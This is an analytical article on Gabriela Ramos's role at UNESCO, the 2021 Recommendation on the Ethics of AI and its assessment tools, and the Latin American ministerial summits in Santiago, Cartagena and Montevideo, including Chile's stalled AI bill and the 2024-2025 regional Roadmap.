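# Gabriela Ramos and UNESCO's ministerial summits on AI ethics in Latin America

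## Ramos, UNESCO and the 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics

Gabriela Ramos is a Mexican economist who in 2020 became Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Her department in Paris, the Social and Human Sciences Sector, was responsible for the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. Between 2023 and 2026 ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean met three times, in Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo, to turn the Recommendation into a regional programme. UNESCO organised these summits with the host governments and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Because there were so many organisers, it is easy to overstate or understate Ramos's role, and judging it depends largely on knowing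 what her post allowed her to do.

### UNESCO's powers and Ramos's post

UNESCO sets standards, brings governments together and advises them, but it cannot compel them. Its founding treaty, the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), bars it from intervening in essentially domestic matters. Its General Conference, where each member state has one vote, can adopt conventions, which are treaties that need a two-thirds majority and bind the states that ratify them. It can also adopt recommendations, which need only a simple majority and which states do not have to follow. Each government must still put a recommendation before its competent authorities within a year. It must also report to UNESCO on what it has done about the recommendation, at times set by the General Conference, though the Constitution attaches no penalty to a poor report.

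The General Conference appoints the Director-General for four years, and the Director-General heads the staff and appoints its other members. The Constitution does not mention Assistant Directors-General. They each run one programme sector, with authority from the Director-General, to whom they report. Ramos could therefore direct her sector's work on drafts and tools, speak for the staff in negotiations and sign letters with partners. She had no vote and could not change a text that governments had agreed. She also could not act for Mexico, since UNESCO's staff may not take instructions from any government.

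UNESCO also has a Regional Bureau for Sciences in Montevideo, according to its programme for a regional forum on AI, and a Regional Bureau for Education in Santiago, according to a UNESCO release (2022). The Paris sector supplies methods and specialist staff, and the field offices do much of the work in each country. A November 2025 course for Latin American officials followed this pattern. The Social and Human Sciences Sector organised it in coordination with UNESCO's office in Chile, according to Digital Watch's *Ecuador and Latin America expand skills in ethical AI with UNESCO training* (2025). A UNESCO event in Santiago or Montevideo is therefore not, on its own, evidence that Ramos was involved.

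Ramos's training was in economic diplomacy. Born in 1964, she studied international relations at the Universidad Iberoamericana and public policy at Harvard, then joined Mexico's foreign service. From 1995 to 1998 she handled economic affairs at the foreign ministry, along with relations with the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies. After two years at a consultancy she had helped found, she ran the OECD's Mexico centre from 2000 to 2006. In 2008 she became chief of staff to José Ángel Gurría, the Mexican who then led the OECD, and also the organisation's "sherpa" to the G20, a group of large economies. Sherpas prepare the group's summits and negotiate their texts. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's Director-General, appointed her in 2020, and in 2025 Mexico nominated her for Azoulay's job.

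### What the Recommendation contains

The published text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), moves from the general to the particular in three layers. It opens with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these more definite:

- proportionality and doing no harm
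- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- adaptive governance that involves many stakeholders

The Recommendation then sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and labour, and health.

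Human dignity shows how the layers connect. Under the principle of human oversight, states should always be able to trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity, and as a rule nobody should hand life-and-death decisions to a machine. In the policy area on governance, this means lawmakers should not give AI systems legal personality when they write rules on liability. The Recommendation also states, more bluntly than one expects of a UN text, that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Other passages are directly relevant to Latin American countries, which buy most of their AI from abroad. Developers in countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export, and UNESCO encourages governments to write regional AI strategies as well as national ones.

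The Recommendation uses "should" throughout, and the General Conference recommended that states apply it "on a voluntary basis". The chapter on monitoring is just as loose. States should evaluate their AI policies credibly and transparently, "according to their specific conditions", and may wish to consider an ethics commission or an observatory. The chapter sets no deadline or common indicators, so the only firm duty to report is the general one in UNESCO's Constitution. When journalists raised the lack of enforcement at the launch, UNESCO officials replied that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). This reply hardly addressed the concern, but UNESCO had no better answer to give.

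### Who wrote it

The project began before Ramos arrived. In November 2019 the General Conference told the Director-General to prepare a recommendation, and in March 2020 the Director-General set up a group of 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version by May. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) records that there was then a public consultation that drew more than 800 responses, regional meetings with over 500 participants, and more than 50,000 comments on the text in all. The experts revised their draft by September. An acknowledgement in the document credits the Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences and the bioethics section with having "supported" the group.

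Forty-eight states then sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 incorporating. Ramos's sector probably had most influence on the wording at this stage, which is also the least publicly documented. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes the talks that followed. Around 300 participants, including delegates from 102 member states, met online in April and June 2021. Between the two sessions, delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. They stopped calling access to information a right. Japan thought it too early to rule out legal personality for AI, but the others kept the sentence that did so. Russia and Iran wanted a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data. Most states refused, partly because the text was non-binding and every country's laws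 would stand regardless, so in this case its voluntary status made it easier to keep the text strong.

The adopted text differs from the experts' draft of September 2020 in other ways. It adds the words "on a voluntary basis". The draft also had a line on keeping AI strategies from being "guided only by national and commercial interests and economic competition". The final version expresses only the hope that ethical principles will guide them.

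The UNESCO rapporteur's account of the June session mentions Ramos's office once, in a dispute over two assessment tools that the text would commission from UNESCO. Russia objected to the tools, arguing that evaluating countries was not UNESCO's job, and wanted them available only "upon request". Many states disagreed, and the meeting asked the staff to respond. The Assistant Director-General, identified by office but not by name, said that practical tools and training were part of UNESCO's mandate and that it had a long record of such work with interested states. The tools stayed in the text.

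Later biographies describe her role in grander terms. The University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes in its profile, *Gabriela Ramos*, that she "spearheaded the adoption" of the Recommendation. Project Syndicate, an opinion syndicate, says on its author page, *Gabriela Ramos*, that she "oversaw the development" of it. The second description fits the documents better, because experts drafted the text, governments negotiated it and voted on it, and Ramos ran the staff that served both groups.

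### The two assessment tools

Ramos had a larger role after the Recommendation was adopted. It required UNESCO to build a readiness assessment for countries and to help develop an ethical impact assessment for individual AI systems. Ramos's sector designed the readiness assessment with a panel of more than 20 outside experts. UNESCO launched both tools in Prague on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, where Ramos gave one of the two keynotes. Inria Chile, the Chilean centre of a French computing institute, reported that Carolina Gainza, Chile's undersecretary for science, attended.

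UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out the procedure. A country asks for an assessment, or UNESCO identifies the country in consultation with its field offices. UNESCO secures backing from senior politicians, since the assessors will need data from many ministries. It also forms a national team, which ideally includes a specialist from a regional UNESCO office, officials from the ministry in charge of AI and from other ministries, academics, and people from civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's support. The process includes a launch event with training, possibly a workshop halfway through, and a final workshop where a wider group comments on the draft.

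The questionnaire has five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Teams are not expected to answer every question. Some questions call for judgement, such as whether the national AI strategy has a budget, or whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. Others call for numbers, such as the gender gap in internet access or the distance in kilometres to the nearest data centre, and UNESCO can fill in many of these from existing databases.

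The assessment produces a country report and a roadmap suggesting which institutions to build or strengthen. UNESCO publishes the report, and the government can have a second assessment later. Chile's report, published in 2023, combines the questionnaire findings with concerns raised in a national consultation. UNESCO says the aim is not to rank countries, although it allows comparisons on particular topics.

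A readiness assessment is more an assisted self-examination than an audit, because officials of the government under review sit on the team. Its depth varies with the budget. One advantage of this design is that a ministry will find it harder to disown a diagnosis it helped to write. Under the annex on carrying out an assessment, UNESCO's field offices are responsible for delivery in each country, with support from a member of the Paris staff. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative credits Ramos with leading the deployment of readiness assessments in more than 80 countries, which involved a great deal of work by other people.

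After the country report, the next step is UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), which is mainly for officials who buy AI systems for public bodies. They first describe the system and justify using AI at all. This stage rules out social scoring and mass surveillance. They then go through the Recommendation's principles and check what safeguards exist for each one and who might benefit or be harmed. UNESCO wants officials to start the assessment before the purchase, review their answers once the system is in use, and publish the result.

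### Ramos's case for public rules

Both tools rest on a view that Ramos was arguing in public at the time: companies will not govern AI well by themselves, and most governments are not yet equipped to do it for them. Her fullest early statement of this view is *AI in the Common Interest*, a December 2022 essay written with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist known for her work on the state's role in innovation. Ramos and Mazzucato (2022) called for an end to "the era of light-touch self-regulation." They noted that China and the United States accounted for 80% of private AI investment between 2013 and 2021, but argued that public money had also paid for much of the technology, so the public had a claim on how it developed. If governments waited for harm before stepping in, they warned, taxpayers would pay for the rescue, as they had after the 2008 financial crisis, and with AI a late rescue might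 not work.

The less familiar half of the argument is that governments lose the skill to judge technology when they outsource it, and contractors end up setting the agenda. Ramos and Mazzucato wanted states to invest in their own expertise, keep control of sensitive systems and attach conditions to public funding. Their argument has a clear link to a questionnaire on whether a ministry has the people and laws to cope with AI.

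By the following year ChatGPT had changed the debate, and Ramos (2023) became more specific in *Governing GenAI for all and for good*. She wanted developers to test AI products for safety before release, as makers of other major products must. She suggested that governments consider independent agencies to assess and license AI, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Technology leaders had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, but she wrote that "we do not need a pause" and that governments should speed up their own work instead. She also rejected the common objection that AI moves too fast to regulate and that others will build whatever responsible firms refuse to. People had said the same of chemical and biological weapons, she answered, and regulation has generally worked there. Another common objection was that officials lack the expertise, which she considered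 a reason to hire and train them.

The second reply is stronger than the first. Chemical weapons fall under a binding treaty with inspectors, while the Recommendation is not binding and has no inspectors. Ramos nonetheless wrote that UNESCO's framework "provides the necessary guarantees" for the most advanced models, which is more than a voluntary text can deliver. It can give governments a template and some help, but its effect depends on whether they are willing to act and who pays.

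### The early agreement with CAF

CAF (originally Corporación Andina de Fomento), a development bank that lends mainly to governments and public bodies in Latin America, was a natural partner for UNESCO in the region. On 26 May 2022, six months after the Recommendation's adoption, CAF (2022) announced that its executive president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, and Ramos had signed a letter of intent to put the Recommendation into practice there. The two organisations promised to set up a regional council on AI ethics, with local as well as national governments as members, to support public authorities with methods, guidelines and training.

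Seventeen months before ministers met in Santiago, Ramos had signed a document containing the idea of a standing regional body of governments. It is less clear whose idea it was, because CAF presented the council as a joint pledge and credited neither side. CAF's announcement is also unreliable on details, since it gives the wrong month for the Recommendation and the wrong title for Ramos. It specifies no participating governments, budget or starting date. By the third quarter of 2023, Ramos was listing CAF, the Japanese government, the European Commission and a private foundation among the backers helping UNESCO bring its assessment tools to a large group of countries.

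## The Santiago summit of October 2023

Chile's science ministry, UNESCO and CAF brought officials from across the region to Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023 for two overlapping meetings. The larger was a forum on AI ethics at the foreign ministry, where researchers, companies, members of parliament and civil society groups could attend in person or register online. The other was the first ministerial summit, where ministers and senior officials were to agree on a joint declaration. According to the science ministry's press release, carried by Mediabanco (2023), delegations planned to negotiate the text on the first afternoon and sign it the next day at La Moneda, the presidential palace.

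Accounts of the attendance differ because they count different things. The ministry listed 18 countries present on the opening day. Inria Chile (2023), whose director spoke on a panel, wrote that more than 30 countries of the region attended the forum. That would be nearly every state in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Inria Chile gave no list, so the figure may include people who followed online. For the Declaration itself the number is 20, according to both Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) and InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They name the 18 countries from the first day plus Cuba and Ecuador:

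- Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela in South America
- Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico in Central and North America
- Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in the Caribbean

Bolivia, Panama and most of the English-speaking Caribbean are missing from the list.

### The case for acting as a region

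Ramos spoke at the opening, along with Chile's foreign minister Alberto van Klaveren, its science minister Aisén Etcheverry and CAF's president. According to Mediabanco, she said the region was a relevant player in a global conversation and therefore had to "unify its voice" and make its contributions visible. She was pleased that the countries were working from UNESCO's Recommendation. In Radio Nuevo Mundo's report on the signing, she said the countries were looking for answers to generative AI that would reduce inequality and bias and protect human rights, "so that AI adapts to our needs" and not the reverse. She credited Etcheverry with convening the meeting and described UNESCO and CAF as supporting it.

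Etcheverry also wanted a common voice. She said the United Nations would present a proposal on AI governance by December, and that it would be historic for Latin America to join that discussion as a bloc. She hoped that somebody would represent the region in such talks, "hopefully from Chile", a preference that Ramos, as a UNESCO official, could hardly have expressed. Van Klaveren argued for better representation too, and also for the region's sovereignty over its technological capabilities, a theme absent from Ramos's published remarks. The science ministry made the argument about culture, warning in its release that AI developers, until then mostly in the Global North, would take account of the region's cultures, languages and data only if it had joint representation abroad.

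All of them called for one voice, and CAF's president also spoke of the region as a bloc. Ramos added the link to the Recommendation and an emphasis on bias, inequality and rights. Chile contributed the ambition to lead the region, the UN deadline and the language of sovereignty.

Some of these arguments are better reasons than others for acting as a region. Biased algorithms and lost privacy are the weakest, because they worry governments everywhere and each government can legislate against them at home. Culture and language are a better reason, because foreign developers have little incentive to serve small markets and neighbours could pool data and computing power. But pooling costs money, and the 20 countries have at least four official languages. The argument for a common voice is the strongest. Saint Lucia has almost no influence alone in a UN negotiation, and even Brazil has more with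 19 other countries behind it. But the governments would have to agree on what to say, and their politics ranged from those of Chile and Uruguay to those of Cuba and Venezuela.

### What the ministers signed

Twenty governments negotiated the four-page *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) in one afternoon. Its footnotes suggest they could work this quickly because much of the wording comes from UN resolutions and the Recommendation. Some also comes from a Montevideo declaration of March 2023, which is separate from the one ministers adopted there in 2024.

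The ministers said that AI could make their economies more productive and inclusive, but that it also threatened jobs, privacy and democracy and could widen existing inequalities. They said developing countries had been absent or poorly represented in the forums where governments coordinate on technology. They also wanted people in the region to take part in research and development, not just supply raw data or do low-value manual annotation (labelling examples by hand to train AI systems). This last point, the sharpest in the text, comes from the March 2023 declaration rather than from UNESCO.

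UNESCO's influence is clearest in the Declaration's principles. The ministers adopted all ten from the Recommendation and added gender equality, accessibility and information security. They also committed to considering the Recommendation's policy areas and two assessment tools when drawing up national policies. Governments had therefore signed a text that drew on the work of Ramos's sector. But the Declaration omits the Recommendation's most concrete provisions and contains nothing on social scoring, mass surveillance or legal personality for AI systems.

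The summit's eleven proclamations are mostly statements of what is important or desirable. The countries called monitoring AI's effect on workers a priority, better training data positive, and sharing computing infrastructure advisable. They also agreed to begin analyzing whether they needed new legal frameworks, and said the analysis should balance rules that apply before harm occurs with support for innovation.

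At the end of the declaration, the ministers created a Working Group "with a view to" establishing an intergovernmental AI council for the region, within the framework of the Recommendation. They chose Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. Each country promised to appoint a contact person.

The council resembled the one in Ramos's 2022 letter of intent with CAF, but the ministers left out local governments and put off creating it. They set up only the group that might lead to a council, but the Chilean release referred to the council "that will be created", and Ramos later thanked Chile for its leadership in "establishing" it.

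The Working Group is also easy to confuse with the technical group on AI policy described in CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). That group is part of a separate regional digital agenda, with CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, as its secretariat. Chile's science ministry also coordinated that group, along with Chile's national AI centre (Cenia) and Uruguay's digital agency.

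### A declaration without money or deadlines

The Declaration requires little of governments, which could meet their firmest commitment by giving Chile the name of an official. It has no budget and no duty to report, and it sets a date only for Chile's working meeting, not for the council. The ministers agreed only to "evaluate requesting" two more years of support for the Working Group from UNESCO and CAF, which had helped pay for the summit.

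In the hosts' press release, the ministry cited UNESCO and wrote that governments urgently needed to speed up their work on AI governance and go beyond "voluntary commitments", for the sake of public safety and economic and political stability. The ministry was commenting on AI policy in general, before anyone had signed the Declaration, but the argument seems to apply to the Declaration too, since its commitments are also voluntary. The ministry's answer was that the forum, the summit and the future council would give governments permanent places to exchange views and take decisions.

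The Santiago text did at least lead to further meetings. Ministers who met in Cartagena in August 2024 stressed the importance of the process begun in Santiago and of its Working Group, in a declaration published by Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC (2024). The *Declaracion Montevideo* (2024) also credits the first summit with laying the foundations.

Rodrigo Durán of Cenia gave the forum a reason for not rushing into binding rules. According to Inria Chile, he said that officials tend to respond to public distrust with regulation, while "the legislator does not fully understand what he is regulating". He still thought the European Union had regulated well because it could build on earlier legislation, and that Chile had to catch up, notably on data protection and cybersecurity. On this view, a voluntary declaration is a reasonable first step, provided that national laws follow.

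A common defence of non-binding texts is that governments later write their principles into law. Chile is the best place to test this claim, since no other signatory had worked as closely with UNESCO.

### Chile's readiness assessment

Chile had several reasons to host. It had adopted a national AI policy in 2021, and the ministry pointed to Chile's first place on several measures in a new Latin American AI index. Cenia, a Chilean centre, compiled that index with CEPAL's support, so Chile was partly assessing itself. Its work with UNESCO was better evidence of its standing. In the foreword to UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023), Ramos called Chile "the very first country to complete" the assessment.

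Foresight Consultancy carried out the assessment and drafted the report with help from the science ministry. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity, provided funding. More than 200 people took part in round tables in six regions, and more than 100 experts joined online sessions. Most of this happened in June and July 2023, so Chile was well into the assessment when the ministers arrived.

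The assessors found that Chile had good networks and a serious AI policy but old laws. The 2021 policy had 70 priority actions and about US$32 million in public investment. The privacy law dated from 1999, and Congress had approved only four of some sixty proposed amendments to it. No single authority enforced data protection. No law governed how public bodies bought AI, though the state purchasing agency had published guidance in December 2022. Nobody had to tell citizens when an AI system was in use.

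Chile also had weaknesses beyond its laws. It spent 0.34% of GDP on research and development in 2020, low for an OECD member. According to UNESCO's notice launching the report, fixed high-speed networks reached 70% in urban areas but only 10% in rural ones in 2022. Concentration of AI talent was more than twice as high among men as among women. But venture capital investment in Chilean AI start-ups grew from $4 million in 2018 to $91 million in 2020.

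To address these gaps, the report urged Chile to speed up passage of its pending data protection and cybersecurity bills, update its AI policy, and try out regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It also suggested AI strategies for municipalities. Experts consulted for the report listed obstacles, including the difficulty of making long-term policy under Chile's four-year presidential terms.

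### Chile's AI bill

On 2 May 2024 the government presented an updated AI policy and a bill to regulate AI, at an event in La Moneda that UNESCO's Director-General attended. UNESCO (2024) announced that both followed its recommendations. Etcheverry said that the new policy had incorporated the results of the readiness assessment, and Ramos said from Paris that the report had helped bring concrete results to Chilean policy and legislation. The bill began its passage through Congress on 7 May, according to the Poder Judicial de Chile's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024).

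The claim of influence is convincing for the policy, because the minister responsible confirmed it, but weaker for the bill. A group of parliamentarians had already introduced their own AI bill in April 2023, six months before the summit. The government's bill sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to none evident. This structure is European, and the Senate has described the EU's AI law as the bill's inspiration. The bill's ethical principles do match UNESCO's, and it would ban social scoring, in line with the Recommendation. But in its announcement, UNESCO credited the assessment and did not mention the Santiago Declaration.

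The Chamber of Deputies merged the two bills and approved the result, according to CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*. José Antonio Kast then succeeded Gabriel Boric as president, and by August 2026 his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, was calling Boric's bill "incongruous" and planning to replace all of it, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She looked to the United States and Singapore as models because they encourage investment. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported in October that her version would have no risk categories.

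Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, reported experts' warnings that the difficulty would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. In early November, Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) described legal and technical objections within the government, from the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress. The finance ministry also had reservations, and the cost of a proposed tax break for technology firms was particularly contentious.

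A Senate committee had been waiting for the new text. When it did not arrive, the committee voted unanimously to approve the existing bill in principle, which cleared it for the full Senate. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) reported that the bill would set up a body to supervise compliance and audit high-risk systems, with fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units (about US$1.4 million).

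The government filed its replacement on deadline day. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, described a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the state's role, and leaves penalties to other laws. In early December 2026, more than three years after the summit, Chile had two very different proposals before its Senate and no AI law.

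Chile has made more progress on data protection. Congress passed a new law that creates a dedicated agency, as the assessment had urged, although the bill was already in its final stages when the assessment was written. In October 2026 a Senate committee backed a proposal to delay the law's entry into force by a year, to December 2027, according to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026).

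Chile's experience only partly supports the defence of non-binding texts. UNESCO's principles and assessment informed the national policy and, less directly, a bill. But they did not bind the next government, and Lincolao could argue that her approach fits the Santiago Declaration, which asked countries only to analyse the need for new rules and to balance precaution with innovation.

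## The Cartagena and Montevideo meetings of 2024

The ministers left Santiago in October 2023 with a Working Group but no list of tasks for it. The region's governments met on AI twice more in 2024, at Colombia's own summit in Cartagena in August and at the second ministerial summit, which Uruguay hosted with UNESCO and CAF in Montevideo in October. In Montevideo the ministers adopted a first list of joint tasks, and their texts no longer mentioned the regional AI council they had planned in Santiago.

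### Colombia's summit in Cartagena

Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC, hosted the Cartagena summit on 8 and 9 August 2024. President Gustavo Petro took part, and the technology minister, Mauricio Lizcano, said the region needed to "go from being consumers of technology to producers" (CAF, 2024). CAF counted 300 guests and 22 ministers.

Ramos had a very small part. The agenda for the second day, MinTIC's *Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, lists a five-minute slot for her pre-recorded message at 10:30, more than an hour after the slot for adopting the declaration. It lists UNESCO's regional director, Esther Kuisch-Laroche, as moderator of the ministers' round table for 80 minutes.

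The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias para la Gobernanza, la Construcción de Ecosistemas* (2024) lists 17 governments. Mexico, which had joined the Santiago Declaration, is not among them, while Guyana, Panama and Curaçao (an autonomous part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands) are new. The 17 kept the Santiago Declaration's wish for a common voice and made it slightly more specific by saying they would use the regional meetings to coordinate their positions for international talks on AI. They had in mind the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted six weeks later. Their own position was still very general. They wanted any international framework to reflect the region's circumstances and to help close its gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity. Cuba entered a reservation against the paragraph of thanks, which names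 organisations that do not represent every country in the region.

The Cartagena meeting's additions mostly concerned education and "ecosystems", roughly the computing power, data, skills and institutions that AI developers need. The governments said they would encourage exchanges on infrastructure and computing capacity. They also promised to share good practice on building general-purpose AI models in Spanish and Portuguese, with data that reflect the region's cultures. That promise takes up the cultural argument from Santiago but leaves out English and Dutch, the official languages of Guyana and Suriname. On education, the governments wanted AI teaching at different levels of schooling and in job training, certificates for students and professionals, and critical media literacy. The agenda lists education ministers or officials from Argentina, Ecuador, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago,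 which may explain the emphasis on education.

Most of these commitments are promises to exchange good practice, with no project, date or responsible body. UNESCO's readiness assessment appears as an example of a useful diagnostic tool, alongside a similar one from the UN Development Programme. At the Montevideo meeting, which UNESCO co-organised, the ministers mentioned only UNESCO's tool and expressed interest in seeing every country in the region use it.

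### Organisers and guests in Montevideo

UNESCO and CAF organised the Montevideo summit of 3 and 4 October 2024 with Agesic, the digital agency of Uruguay's presidency. Most of it was a conference, with panels that included Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. CAF's advance programme, *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2024), scheduled the ministers' own session for the second morning only, with 105 minutes to present national priorities, 40 minutes for the Roadmap (the list of joint tasks) and 15 minutes to approve the declaration and agree on where to meet next.

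The Roadmap was drafted before the summit, and its text is dated 2 October, the day before the opening. National "focal points", the contact people whom governments had promised in Santiago to appoint, chose its actions, and the ministers thanked them for this work.

The programme lists six appearances by Ramos over the two days. She was to speak at the opening of the conference and at the opening and close of the ministers' session, and to present a second phase of the UNESCO–CAF partnership with CAF's Christian Asinelli. She was also to moderate a panel on the readiness assessment, with officials from Argentina, Colombia, Mexico, Jamaica and Paraguay, and then the presentation of Uruguay's own assessment. Her attendance is likely but unconfirmed, because the programme shows only what was planned, and neither the Montevideo Declaration nor Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*, an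 account by a telecoms company that took part, mentions her.

If Ramos followed the programme, she was one of the summit's most visible figures and an advocate for her sector's tool. But Agesic was the host, and its director, Hebert Paguas, had nearly as many slots as she did. Among UNESCO's field staff, Kuisch-Laroche was to moderate a panel of entrepreneurs, and Ernesto Fernández Polcuch, the head of the Montevideo office, was to help close the event. The evidence does not show who in UNESCO worked on the texts with the focal points.

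Reports of attendance differ again. The OECD lists 15 participants:

- Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay in South America
- El Salvador, Honduras, Mexico and Panama in Central and North America
- Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica in the Caribbean

Telefónica puts the number at more than 20 countries. Neither explains its count, but there are two plausible reasons for the gap. The programme includes officials from Argentina and Guyana, which are not on the OECD's list, and speakers from Spain and the US State Department, so a count of every country represented would be higher than a count of governments in the ministers' session. Telefónica may also have taken a figure for the whole regional process and applied it to the Montevideo meeting alone. UNESCO staff used "more than 20 countries" for the whole process, as González Alarcón did the following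 month in the presentation *Inteligencia artificial, una conversación social, no técnica* (2024).

According to the OECD's list, only 13 of the 20 governments behind the Santiago Declaration were in Montevideo. Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Suriname, Venezuela, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines were absent, which left Jamaica as the only English-speaking state. That is a weak basis for a bloc that wants to speak for the whole region. However, Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Suriname had signed the Cartagena text two months earlier, so participation seems to have varied from meeting to meeting.

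### What the ministers decided

The *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) is mainly about organisation. The ministers approved the Roadmap and made their summit an annual event where they would check progress. They turned the Working Group into a permanent forum and told it to write its own terms of reference, which suggests it had gone a year without any. Uruguay took over leadership of the group from Chile, and the Presidencia de Uruguay still described the country as its chair in 2025.

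UNESCO and CAF offered to continue as the group's technical secretary and committed to providing technical and financial assistance. The wording in Santiago had been more tentative. The ministers did not specify an amount or say how the two organisations would divide the cost.

The ministers also stressed each country's power to set policy according to its own interests, priorities and laws. They called the Roadmap a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty", which had been Chile's theme in Santiago rather than Ramos's. But they also wanted a readiness assessment in every country to build up a regional diagnosis, and they were still far from that goal. González Alarcón reported in November 2024 that of the 58 countries worldwide taking part in the assessment, 24 had yet to start and only six had finished and presented it.

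### The Roadmap's eleven tasks

The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) sets out eleven "products" in five priority areas. Governments were to complete nearly all of the products within 12 months.

| Priority area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | Map the region's AI rules and how they are changing; develop a method for drafting AI rules and supervising compliance; convene a subgroup on disinformation amplified by AI, especially in elections |
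| Skills and the future of work | Develop or adapt a framework for AI literacy; run workshops for government leaders and decision-makers |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchange research and experience on women in AI, and write a guide to gender in digital policy; study racism and discrimination in AI, with a focus on public security |
| Environment, sustainability and climate change | Write a guide to using AI for disaster resilience and environmental protection; study the water, electricity and emissions costs of AI itself |
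| Infrastructure | Study demand for high-performance computing and ways of sharing it; write guidelines on governing the data used to train algorithms |

Nine of the eleven tasks involve writing a study, guide, framework or method. The other two are the disinformation subgroup and the workshops. None of the eleven requires a government to pass a law, buy a computer or stop using a system. On work, for instance, the Roadmap cites a 2020 OECD estimate that automation threatened more than a quarter of the region's jobs, compared with an OECD average of 14%. In response, it proposes training for officials and a literacy framework that countries could use in their own programmes.

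The tasks are modest because the focal points had to weigh whether each one was feasible and whether technical assistance was available for it, which favoured the kind of work that UNESCO and CAF already do. For example, UNESCO and CAF promised to help any country apply the method for drafting rules if it asked. The same item provides for annual reports on how the region is using UNESCO's two assessment tools.

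Muñoz (2024), a former head of Colombia's presidential office, went further in *Inteligencia artificial*, an analysis for Spain's Fundación Carolina, and described the Roadmap as based almost entirely on UNESCO's Recommendation. That is true of much of it, since governance, work, gender and the environment are all policy areas in the Recommendation, but less true of infrastructure. The case for a computing study rests on a regional index that found few computing centres and little investment in cloud services, and the governments had themselves raised shared computing as a concern in Santiago and Cartagena. The interest at Cartagena in Spanish and Portuguese models led to no task in the Roadmap, even though the head of Chile's AI centre, Cenia, was on the Montevideo programme to present plans for a Latin American language model.

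### One task from wording to result

The study of racism and discrimination in public security is the Roadmap's most politically sensitive item, and it illustrates how the Roadmap was supposed to work. Its wording is reasonably precise. Researchers were to examine bias and the use of AI in public safety, and to consider how gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status combine to make some people more vulnerable. The study is also the closest the Roadmap comes to the Recommendation's warning against mass surveillance, which the ministers had left out in Santiago.

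Responsibility for the tasks is much vaguer. The governments and the Working Group lead on all eleven, and UNESCO and CAF provide money and expertise. For each priority area, the group was to propose a subgroup of interested countries, which would then agree on the study's scope, milestones and participants. So when the ministers approved the study, it had no lead country, no author and no budget. No government promised to open its police records to the researchers, and without those records such a study can reveal little about how police forces actually use AI.

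The Working Group was to review progress on the agreed products twice a year and report to the next summit. The Roadmap contains no indicators or targets, so the only test is whether the study exists. A thin literature review would meet that test, as would a thorough investigation that every interior ministry ignored. The test would be meaningful if the Roadmap had also asked governments to respond to the findings, or at least to publish a list of the AI systems their police use.

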